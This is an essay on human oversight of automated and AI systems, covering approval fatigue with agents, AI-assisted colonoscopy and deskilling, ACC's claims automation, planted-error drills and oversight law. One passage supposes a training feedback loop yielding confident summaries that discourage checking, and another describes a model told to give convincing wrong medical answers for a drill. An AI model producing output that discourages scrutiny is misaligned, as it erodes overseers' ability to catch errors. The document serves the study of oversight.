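Users can also overlook a high failure rate for whole tasks when single steps usually succeed. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, a 50-step task has about a 40% chance of containing at least one mistake. Yet the user sees 99 good steps for every bad one and is tempted to approve the next one unread. If the user assigns ten such tasks a day and must approve every step, that makes 500 requests. Reading each for 30 seconds would take more than four hours. Approving each after two seconds would take about 17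 minutes, but the user might miss all five mistakes expected that day.

Mitchell and colleagues use "approval fatigue" for the point at which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It closely resembles the alert fatigue of doctors who dismiss prescription warnings.

Mitchell and colleagues do not report how often users approve an agent's requests. An approval rate would be hard to interpret by itself, because a user who approves 99% of requests from an agent that is right 99% of the time may be checking perfectly or not at all. Mitchell and colleagues propose two measures that would reveal more: whether users spend less time on each review while approving just as often, and whether they catch errors deliberately planted in the agent's output.

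People who do review the work also take shortcuts. Simkute and colleagues report that programmers using early coding assistants scanned long suggestions for familiar keywords and structures, and that some found it harder to spot errors in code they had not written. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save a lot of reading, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests find only the kinds of fault they cover.

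Developers often train language models on people's reactions to the models' output. If tired users readily approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, training could produce more summaries that discourage checking. This risk has no close counterpart in the older research, because autopilots did not become more reassuring when pilots stopped watching the instruments. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened with agents.

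### Do doctors lose skill when a machine helps them look?

Bainbridge expected operators to lose skills they no longer used. The best-known test of this with deep learning comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to examine the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

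*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, all of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

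The doctors' unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired. The number rose mainly because Poland's screening programme was suspended, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, so the mix of patients may also have changed. Detection rates fell most at the two centres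 where they had been highest, and unusually high rates tend to fall back even when nothing else changes.

The results on days with AI add to the doubt, because doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before they had it. An earlier trial had found that this device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have brought the rate to about 34%. Something may therefore have lowered detection whether or not the software was on. The heavier workload could have done so, or doctors could have begun to search less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have helped to separate these explanations.

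Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose much skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on the software to spot growths may put more attention into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmless only if hospitals ensure that doctors can still manage when the software is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues describe the study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

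In many randomised trials of AI, the doctors who work without it in the comparison group also use it at other times. If that use makes them worse when they work without it, the trials will overstate the benefit of AI.

### What happened when the software was taken away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian percentages in the table are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

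| Colonoscopies with a finding | Before AI | While AI was in use | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, examinations without AI | 28.4% | 22.4% | not studied |
| Poland, examinations with AI | none | 25.3% | not studied |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After the software was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its original rate. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher odds. This makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 31% unlikely for polyps of this size, but a loss confined to smaller growths would not have shown up.

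Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it completely. Doctors who get help on most days might search less actively on the others, then readjust once they no longer get help at all.

A Japanese study does not fit this explanation well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues report on a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so examinations with and without it went on side by side, as in Poland. Over three years and 4,712 patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time, which could have hidden a loss.

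These studies provide little evidence that using AI for a few months permanently damages an experienced doctor's skill. They leave open whether some doctors search less carefully on days without it.

Doctors can lose unaided skill without patients doing worse overall. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the AI software and fell slightly, from 51.8% to 51.1%, at those that did not. But the software did not increase detection of other growths that matter for cancer prevention, such as sessile serrated lesions, so doctors still have to find those largely by themselves. Supervisors need the skill to find what the machine misses, and that skill can decline even while the overall detection rate rises.

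### Skills that never form

An experienced doctor who has grown used to AI once knew how to search without it and may recover the habit with practice, but a trainee who has always had AI may never have learned to search. A study that compares doctors before and after they get the software cannot detect this failure to learn, because the trainee has no earlier skill to lose. Researchers have to compare people who trained in different ways.

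*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three new doctors who trained with AI with three who trained without it. Each performed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies during training. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor performed without AI after training, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and serrated lesions in 12.5%, compared with 7.1%.

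This result is less firm than the 6,000 patients make it look, because it compares two groups of three doctors who were not assigned at random. Doctors differ a lot in how many adenomas they find. Even if every AI-trained doctor had outperformed every doctor in the other group, a random split of the six would produce that result one time in 20.

The software could still plausibly teach trainees, because it marks a growth while they are looking at that part of the bowel. A trainee who had overlooked the growth learns at once what it looks like. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent marks also encouraged a habit of careful inspection. Results from the inexperienced doctors in Norway only weakly support the idea that the software teaches. Their rate was higher after the software's removal than at the start, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the patients they saw. Three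 of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that last phase, too few to show much about them individually.

These colonoscopy trainees guided the camera and searched the bowel themselves, with software assisting. That may matter, because Kessel and Wickens found that skill carried over from steering to watching but not the other way. A new programmer who only approves an agent's code, or a new radiologist who only confirms a program's findings, gets much less practice at doing the work. Good results from colonoscopy training are therefore weak evidence about jobs in which the software does the work first and the beginner checks it.

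There is little evidence on those jobs. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, Van Zyl (2026) calls the loss of opportunities to learn "inhibition to upskilling". The paper's example is an intern who accepts an AI system's diagnosis without examining the client thoroughly, and so never practises forming one. Van Zyl argues that this could happen but does not measure it in interns.

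The worry is at least as old as Bainbridge's paper on plant operators. Deep learning extends it to skills such as reading images, which earlier software could seldom take over. Calafiore describes an editorial warning that the software may hide a trainee's lack of skill until someone removes the software. While the software is working, a trainee who can search a bowel alone and one who mostly waits for its marks may have similar detection rates. A hospital would have to test them without the software to find out which could notice a growth the software had missed.

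## Can the work be divided so that nobody has to watch a reliable machine?

Testing doctors without their software helps a hospital keep its supervisors capable. Zerilli and colleagues propose reducing the need for supervisors by splitting a decision into parts. They would fully automate a part only if a machine does it almost perfectly, and have people do the other parts themselves. Nobody would have to watch the machine, because it would handle only the parts on which it had passed the better-than-human threshold.

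One of their examples is border control, where an electronic gate checks passports while customs officers and sniffer dogs do the searching. The officers can ignore the gate only if it hardly ever fails. If it fails now and then, someone has to watch it while also searching bags, and Parasuraman and colleagues found that people became complacent about watching a machine when they had other work to do at the same time. Automating a smaller part of a decision therefore doesn't remove the control problem by itself, but it helps because a machine is more likely to do a narrow task almost perfectly.

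Zerilli and colleagues set out six principles for such systems. Division of labour means everyone knows which parts of the work people do and which the machine does. Complementarity gives each part to whichever does it better. Dynamism lets people and machines hand work back and forth where both are competent, which also keeps people in practice. Co-evolution lets users adapt the tool as their needs change, and pragmatism fits it to existing working habits, even old-fashioned ones. Context-sensitivity means the right balance among these principles depends on the decision.

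In 1983, Bainbridge already thought it was not enough to give people and machines the tasks each does best, because this ignores how the two work together and how people keep their skills and motivation. She also warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. For example, someone who sees only difficult cases may forget what an ordinary one looks like. Her suggestions included letting operators briefly run the plant by hand each shift, which is a simple form of dynamism.

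### Claims that a computer may accept but not decline

Zerilli and colleagues' main example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which pays for treatment and lost earnings after accidents, whoever was at fault. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. According to eHealthNews.nz, processing them by hand took 60 staff. In September 2018, ACC introduced a system that approves straightforward claims by itself.

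Zerilli and colleagues describe three checkpoints. The system first checks that the claim contains all the essential information. It then looks for words that identify the kind of accident, such as a fall or a rugby injury. Finally, it uses statistical models built from 12 million past claims to determine whether it can accept the claim. A claim that fails any checkpoint goes to a member of staff. ACC (2018), however, says that the accident categories identified in the second step serve injury prevention and reporting and do not affect or delay the decision on cover.

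The main model estimates how likely ACC is to accept a claim. It adds up numbers from look-up tables, including one for each of more than 80,000 diagnoses and smaller ones for facts such as the claimant's age and how late the claim arrived. If the total is above a threshold, the system accepts the claim. If it is slightly below, a second model estimates the claim's complexity, and the system accepts simple claims because they cost too little to justify a closer look. Staff decide the rest. A claim for both a sprained ankle and alcohol poisoning would go to staff, because a low score for either diagnosis is enough to stop the system from accepting the whole claim.

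These models use logistic regression, not deep learning. ACC chose it partly because people can see how each fact affects the score. The tables also let ACC plan for unfamiliar cases: a very rare diagnosis gets a large negative number, so a person always decides the claim. A neural network has no single number that could do this, so the example is better evidence for dividing work with a readable model than with a network.

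The system cannot decline a claim, so a mistake can cost ACC money but can't deny anyone cover. Zerilli and colleagues admire this restriction because it turns a potentially high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one. ACC (2025) confirmed that the restriction still applied in January 2025, when the corporation was accepting about 97% of claims, most of them automatically.

The division also gives staff a more absorbing job. When they processed every claim, they approved about 96 in 100. If the system now accepts about 90 in 100 and ACC declines three in total, staff decide the other ten and decline about three of them. A person who declines claims that often is less likely to approve them out of habit.

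### Seven mistakes in 37,000 checks

ACC (2022) released its 2019 and 2020 internal reviews of the system. In its first year, the system automatically processed 1.18 million claims from submission to acceptance. The share of claims approved within an hour rose from less than 20% to 65%.

Each week, staff checked about 650 of the claims the models had classified as acceptable. By October 2019, they had checked 37,000 and found seven that ACC should not have accepted, or about one in 5,300. At that rate, about 220 of the first year's automatic acceptances would have been wrong. ACC's consultants had advised rebuilding the models if errors exceeded 30 in 20,000 checks, and the highest count by then was five.

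But the staff who made these checks were also supervising a very reliable machine. They found a mistake about once every eight weeks, which gave them little reason to look closely. If they caught half of the wrong acceptances, the true rate would still be tiny, but if they caught only one in ten, it would be about 38 in 20,000, high enough to require new models. We can't tell from the count of seven which is closer to the truth.

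The checks did reveal that the models had no way of detecting when the accident described could not have caused the injury. Most of the mistakes that staff found were of this kind.

ACC has repeatedly changed how it divides claims between the system and its staff. At first, the system accepted 70% of claims, excluding specialist types such as hearing loss, and this left staff under considerable pressure. ACC raised the target to 90% by early 2019 and to 95% during the 2020 Covid lockdown, when it was worried about staffing. The target later fell to 93%, then returned to 95%. The 2020 review advised against lowering the main model's threshold further. It also warned that accepting more complex claims automatically could let more expensive ones through unnoticed.

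Dividing the work also requires sorting the cases correctly. ACC used a separate program to assign accepted claims to teams of case managers. Finity's *External Review of Accident Compensation Corporation* (2025) reports that this program sorted claims badly and wasted the teams' time, and that ACC was replacing it. Some of Finity's interviewees also said that front-line staff tended not to question whether a claimant qualified for cover or support. Finity thinks that gaps in skills, clinical support and guidance may explain this. So when a claim is automatically accepted by mistake, staff may be slow to correct it.

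### A tool that looks for payments to stop

ACC has since adopted another tool, HICO, that works in the opposite direction. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, explains that it uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to search medical notes, imaging and transcripts of conversations with claimants. It flags people with minor injuries, such as sprains, who may no longer qualify for weekly payments. Staff then review each flagged claim and decide.

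In the trial, clinical advisors recommended stopping support in 23.5% of the claims reviewed with HICO, compared with about 15% in manual reviews. HICO may have been better at finding people who no longer qualified, but the advisors may also have deferred to it. ACC told staff who referred a claim to an advisor to explain why they thought the person's incapacity was unrelated to the injury, which could steer a review towards stopping payments. ACC listed over-reliance by staff among the risks.

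Staff evidently do not follow every flag. Walton (2026), in *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions*, reports that about half of the 2,100 claims flagged since mid-2026 led to no change. In the other half, ACC increased, modified or suspended the person's support, but an executive could not say how often it did each. To test whether the flag influences advisors, ACC could show two groups of advisors the same claims and tell only one group that HICO had flagged the claims.

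The tool is too small to explain most of the rise in suspension letters, from 17,310 in 2021 to 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. But its mistakes matter more to claimants than those of the 2018 system, because an injured person can lose their income if an advisor follows a mistaken flag.

### When should a machine pass a case to a person?

ACC's 2018 system divides the work by case instead of splitting every decision into parts. Designs in which a system decides some cases and passes the rest to a person are called deferral. A simple rule is to pass on case x if

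$$h(x) + k < m(x)$$

Here h(x) is the probability that the person gets the case wrong, m(x) is the probability that the system does, and k is the cost of the person's time on a case divided by the cost of a mistake. If the time costs $30 and a mistake costs $1,000, k is 0.03.

The table applies this rule to 10,000 invented cases.

| Type of case | Number | System's error rate | Person's error rate + time | Who decides | Errors |
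|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 0.5% | 2% + 3% = 5% | System | 45 |
| Unusual | 800 | 12% | 5% + 3% = 8% | Person | 40 |
| Very hard | 200 | 30% | 28% + 3% = 31% | System | 60 |

Together they make 145 errors, whereas the system alone would make 201 and the person alone 276. The system keeps the very hard cases even though the person is slightly better at them, because the improvement isn't worth the extra time. The rule also helps explain ACC's changes to its targets. When staff are overloaded, their time is scarcer, so the system should pass them fewer cases.

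This version treats all errors as equally bad. ACC's system in effect treats a wrong refusal as so bad that the computer is never allowed to make one.

The rule depends on good estimates of both error rates. Suppose the developer believes the system errs in 6% of the unusual cases, when the true figure is 12%. The system then keeps all 800 and makes 96 errors, where the person would have made 40.

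The estimate of the person's error rate can also be wrong, partly because dividing the work changes the person's job. The 5% figure may come from a time when staff saw unusual cases mixed with routine ones. If a day of nothing but unusual cases tires them and raises their error rate to 13%, they make 104 errors, more than the system would have made.

Distribution shift is more dangerous because, under deferral, it can affect cases that nobody sees. Suppose clinics change how they fill in a form, and the system's errors on 500 apparently routine cases rise from two or three to about 150, or 30%. The deferral rule still estimates a 0.5% error rate, so it passes none of these cases to a person. Even a complacent supervisor watching them might eventually have noticed something odd.

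An organisation that uses deferral therefore still needs to check a random sample of the cases the system keeps. In a sample of 650 routine cases, the expected number of errors would rise from about three to about 14 after the change, which would be a clear warning if the checkers recognised the errors.

### One radiologist or two

The Swedish mammography trial, MASAI, used AI to decide how many radiologists read each examination, with at least one reading every examination. Normally, two radiologists read each one. In the AI group, one radiologist read the examinations that the AI system, Transpara, scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. If a tenth of examinations score 10, then 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%, which is close to the 44% reduction in the interim results.

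Gommers and colleagues published the full results, covering about 106,000 women, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The detection rate was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%). Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Cancers that appear between screenings are important evidence about missed tumours. A program can raise the share of cancers detected at screening partly by finding slow-growing ones that would not have caused symptoms before the next screening, which does not reduce the number that appear between screenings. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the new arrangement saves work and finds more cancers, but weaker evidence that it misses fewer dangerous ones.

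A good deal of supervision remained. A radiologist still had to read each low-scoring examination, could see the reassuring score, and no longer had a colleague reading the same images. Complacency is likely under these conditions.

Researchers could test for complacency by running the program on the non-AI group's images without showing anyone the scores. They could then compare how many cancers radiologists found in low-scoring examinations in each group. A lower number in the AI group could reflect either complacency or the loss of the second reader. To separate these causes, researchers would need some single readers to work without seeing the score.

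Zerilli and colleagues' remedy would go further and let the program clear some examinations alone. Radiologists would not have to supervise it on those examinations, but they would have no chance at that screening to catch a tumour it missed. MASAI did not test this arrangement.

### Do people and AI do better together than apart?

In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combinations still did better on average than people alone, though they often did worse than AI alone.

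Results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when to overrule advice. Results also varied by type of task, with losses in making decisions and more favourable results in creating content, such as text.

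These averages are little evidence about dividing the work, because in most of the experiments the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their combined result favoured the division, but was so uncertain that it could easily have been due to chance. Zerilli and colleagues' preferred remedy therefore remains largely untested in this literature.

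The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has become much stronger since. It now outperforms people on more tasks, and on such tasks combinations of people and AI tended to do worse than the AI alone. The later reanalysis of the same evidence looked at explanations and feedback but did not test whether dividing the work helps.

### Accountability, colleagues and training

Some decisions cannot be divided, perhaps because the machine is not reliable enough or the law requires a person to decide. An organisation then has to try to make its supervisors more careful.

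Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues take this as a reason to consider random checks and audits. But Parasuraman and Manzey considered the evidence inconclusive, and the 2000 study doesn't show how accountability affects complacency.

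Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough. Doing so made no difference in the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference in Beck's experiment. What people are accountable for also matters. ACC required staff in the HICO trial to review flagged claims within 72 hours, and a supervisor judged mainly on meeting deadlines has a reason to check less.

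Accountability can also make following the machine seem safer. A doctor who overrules a correct warning may have to explain the mistake alone, while one who follows a wrong warning can point to the software. To avoid this, an audit would have to treat both kinds of mistake equally.

Adding a second person may add little protection, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Parasuraman and Manzey report that this can happen when two people monitor the same machine, which fits Skitka's finding that pairs of students did no better than individuals. A second person is more useful if they judge the case without seeing the machine's output or the first person's answer, but that takes almost as much effort as doing the work twice.

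Training has a mixed record, since it helped Skitka's students with only one of the two kinds of error. Parasuraman and Manzey suggest teaching people how to divide their attention, since complacency occurs mainly when people have several tasks. Zerilli and colleagues knew of no evidence that this works and doubt that a short course can overcome such a deep-seated tendency.

### Planted errors

An organisation can also deliberately add mistakes to a system's output to see whether supervisors catch them. Zerilli and colleagues find these "catch trials" particularly promising but want more research. They note that the method works by making a reliable system less reliable "by stealth".

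Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because she thought the operator would stop trusting it. She cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the aid added to their work.

Both expect people to trust the system less, but disagree about whether that is useful. Suppose a supervisor checks 200 outputs a day from a system that errs once in 1,000. A real error appears about once every five days. If the organisation plants one error a day, the supervisor sees six errors in every 1,000 outputs, five of them planted. A supervisor who does not know this will think the system is six times worse than it is, and may start overruling correct outputs.

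The organisation could reduce this risk by revealing each planted error soon after the supervisor responds to it. The supervisor would still have a reason to check, but could form an accurate view of the system. The extra checking would still take time. If real errors are too rare or harmless to be worth looking for, planting fake ones does not change that.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting errors mainly as a test. They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem that one would solve better alone. In a drill, an investigator secretly makes the advice worse than what the person would have decided. A person who rejects the advice passes, while one who accepts it may need a warning or further training.

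In one example, researchers instructed a language model to give a convincing wrong answer to a medical question. The model attributed an abnormal heart sound to a narrowed valve, although the right answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers. This is an easy way to produce many errors, but these may differ from the errors the system makes by itself. A doctor who catches planted errors could still miss a real one caused by an unfamiliar scanner.

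A drill can also do harm if nobody stops it in time. Hunter and colleagues suggest keeping drills away from medical emergencies, possibly by letting some doctors suspend them. For nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. They also warn that employees may become anxious, rely on AI too little after a drill, or switch to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. They recommend explaining each drill's purpose to employees afterwards.

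ACC's weekly checks would be a safer place to start, because the invented claims would not belong to real people. Over a year, ACC could add 100 invented, invalid claims to the roughly 34,000 that staff check. If staff caught 90 of them, the very low error rate found in 2019 would be credible. If they caught ten, ACC would have reason to think the true rate was about ten times the 2019 figure.

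## Do legal duties of human oversight deal with the problem?

ACC could plant invented claims to find out whether its staff catch mistakes. Lawmakers have mostly asked only for a person who can check a system's output and overrule it. This check is then part of the legal protection of patients, defendants and applicants, so a complacent supervisor weakens that protection too.

### A law that names automation bias

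The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its oversight duties to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device. The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system, from deployers, which use it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system. The provider must also enable the supervisor to "remain aware" of automation bias, a possible tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the output.

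Deployers have separate duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and generally keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, not to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a paragraph in the manual is still not enough, because the same article requires effective oversight. The experiments support them, since Lyell's students knew that the alerts could be wrong but usually obeyed the false ones.

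The Act also places the explicit duty to address automation bias on the provider, which has less control over the causes than the hospital. A provider can change the screen and the instructions, but the hospital decides how many images a radiologist reads in an hour and whether a colleague reads them too. Article 26, which covers deployers such as hospitals, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible to read the duty into the article's requirement for competence, training and support, but no court has settled this. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies pointing to an organisational chart and assuming that it is enough.

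Enforcement would also be difficult. If a radiologist accepts a low score and misses a tumour, the mistake alone does not prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions, for example by checking logged review times. Spending two seconds per image would be strong evidence of inadequate checking, but even two minutes would not prove that the radiologist checked properly.

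Article 14 sets a more specific rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is better than having two people check together, although both still know the system's result. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border control and asylum, where mistakes can deprive someone of their liberty.

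None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act partly because the technical standards for complying with it were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties are now due to apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

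### When does a score count as the decision?

*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) examines Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This article instead gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, but even then they can generally state their case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

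The word "solely" in Article 22 creates a loophole. If a bank's computer rejects a loan application without human involvement, the article applies. If an employee sees the computer's score and confirms the rejection, the bank can say that a person decided, even if the employee has never disagreed with a score.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

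The court considered how much the score influences the decision, rather than whether a person formally makes it. The ruling therefore comes close to treating a fully complacent supervisor as no supervisor. But the court did not define "strongly" as a percentage, and a lender may follow most scores because they are right. To tell deference from justified agreement, a court would need to know what supervisors did when the score was wrong.

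Article 22 can also discourage organisations from dividing work between software and people. Van Kolfschooten describes diagnostic software that classifies images and shows a doctor only the borderline ones. Patients whose images no doctor sees could argue that a machine alone decided their case. A hospital can avoid that argument by having a doctor approve every image, even if the doctor is too rushed to look properly. The SCHUFA ruling makes this less attractive, but it concerned credit scores, and it is unsettled how far it applies to medicine.

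### The American test of independent review

US law on medical software comes closest to distinguishing written rules from learned models. Since 2016, some decision support software for health professionals has not counted as a medical device, so its developer does not need FDA clearance. The agency's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as ECGs. It must work with ordinary medical information and support a professional's decision. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

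Two examples from the guidance show how the last condition works.

| | Treatment options for kidney failure | Follow-up options after a mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the advice | Published practice guidelines | Algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites |
| Information used about the patient | Clearly identified | Not adequately disclosed |
| Reason given for this patient | How the patient matches the guidelines' criteria | No key variables shown |
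| Time to review the advice | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Status | Exempt | Regulated as a device |

A doctor using the first tool can find the criteria in the guidelines and compare them with the patient's results, much as a MYCIN user could examine a rule. A doctor using the second tool has a recommendation and a general description of where it came from, so the FDA concludes that this doctor cannot review the basis for the recommendation.

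However, the agency excludes the second tool because its developer does not disclose the inputs, how the training and test cases were distributed, or which variables mattered most, and not simply because the tool learned from data. A developer that supplied this information might satisfy the condition, since the guidance lists AI techniques among the approaches a developer can summarise. Conversely, a tool that recommends depression treatments from published clinical studies fails the condition if the doctor cannot read the full studies.

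The condition therefore depends on disclosure, which helps a supervisor more with some systems than with others. Knowing that age and breast density were the main variables does not let a doctor tell whether the recommendation follows from them. The 2026 revision may make this gap easier to overlook. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* reports that the FDA eased its transparency requirements, so a summary of the method only has to let the intended user understand the basis of the recommendation.

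For much of the software in this field, regulatory status does not depend on whether a program uses rules or weights, because the ban on analysing images and signals covers both. The ban keeps mammogram classifiers under regulation, and would do the same for a program that counted specks of calcium by a written rule. It would also cover the Glasgow ECG program, which relies mainly on rules.

The FDA explains its interpretation partly by automation bias, which it says increases in urgent situations because users have too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the test, even if its reasoning is clear. For example, a tool that predicts a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours is regulated, while a similar tool for longer-term risk can escape regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision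 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the agency for still not explaining when a decision counts as time-critical.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the FDA for supporting its concern with a single article from 2004. The criticism is fair, but newer research would also support the concern. That research gives less support to the emphasis on time. Pathologists, for example, relied only slightly more on a program when they had ten seconds than when they had no limit.

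Lyell's experiment raises a more serious problem for the exemption. The FDA's examples of exempt software include drug interaction alerts, if they also meet the condition on independent review. The law requires only that a professional be able to review the advice. Lyell's students could check similar alerts in a handbook, but many did not, or did not act on what they found.

According to Cooley, the FDA also began in 2026 to tolerate software that offers only one recommendation in some cases, whereas its 2022 guidance required more than one. This change may matter less than it seems, because a list of options is not much of a safeguard by itself. The radiologists in Spitzer's study usually followed the top suggestion even when it was wrong.

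When software fails the independent-review test, FDA scrutiny can partly make up for what the doctor cannot check. This division of labour is sensible if the agency learns how doctors perform with the device, but few cleared AI devices have had a prospective trial. That evidence will matter more with generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering treating a function under continuous clinical supervision differently from one that acts alone. If the FDA regulates a device more lightly because it is supervised, the developer should have to show how many errors the supervisors catch.

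### Do written warnings help judges?

American courts have tried warnings. In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge had seen a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, and mentioned Loomis's high risk when explaining the sentence. Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not properly challenge the scores because the developer treated the weighting of factors as a trade secret.

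In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must warn that the weighting is secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders, and that such tools need regular monitoring and updating. The court upheld Loomis's sentence.

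These warnings give a judge good reasons for general doubt but little help in assessing a particular defendant. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overrate minority defendants doesn't know whether it has overrated this one, or by how much. One judge might ignore the warning and another might discount every high score, including accurate ones. The word "Verify" did not reliably help Skitka's students either, even though they had a gauge to check, and a judge has no gauge that shows whether someone will reoffend.

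The requirement to give independent reasons is stronger, but a judge can meet it while still being influenced by the score. The seriousness of the crime and the offender's record will support a range of sentences. If a high score moves a judge from four years to six, the judge can still justify six years without mentioning the score. Similarly, a false computer reading changed the recommendations of residents in Southern and Arnsten's study more than their interpretation of the ECG.

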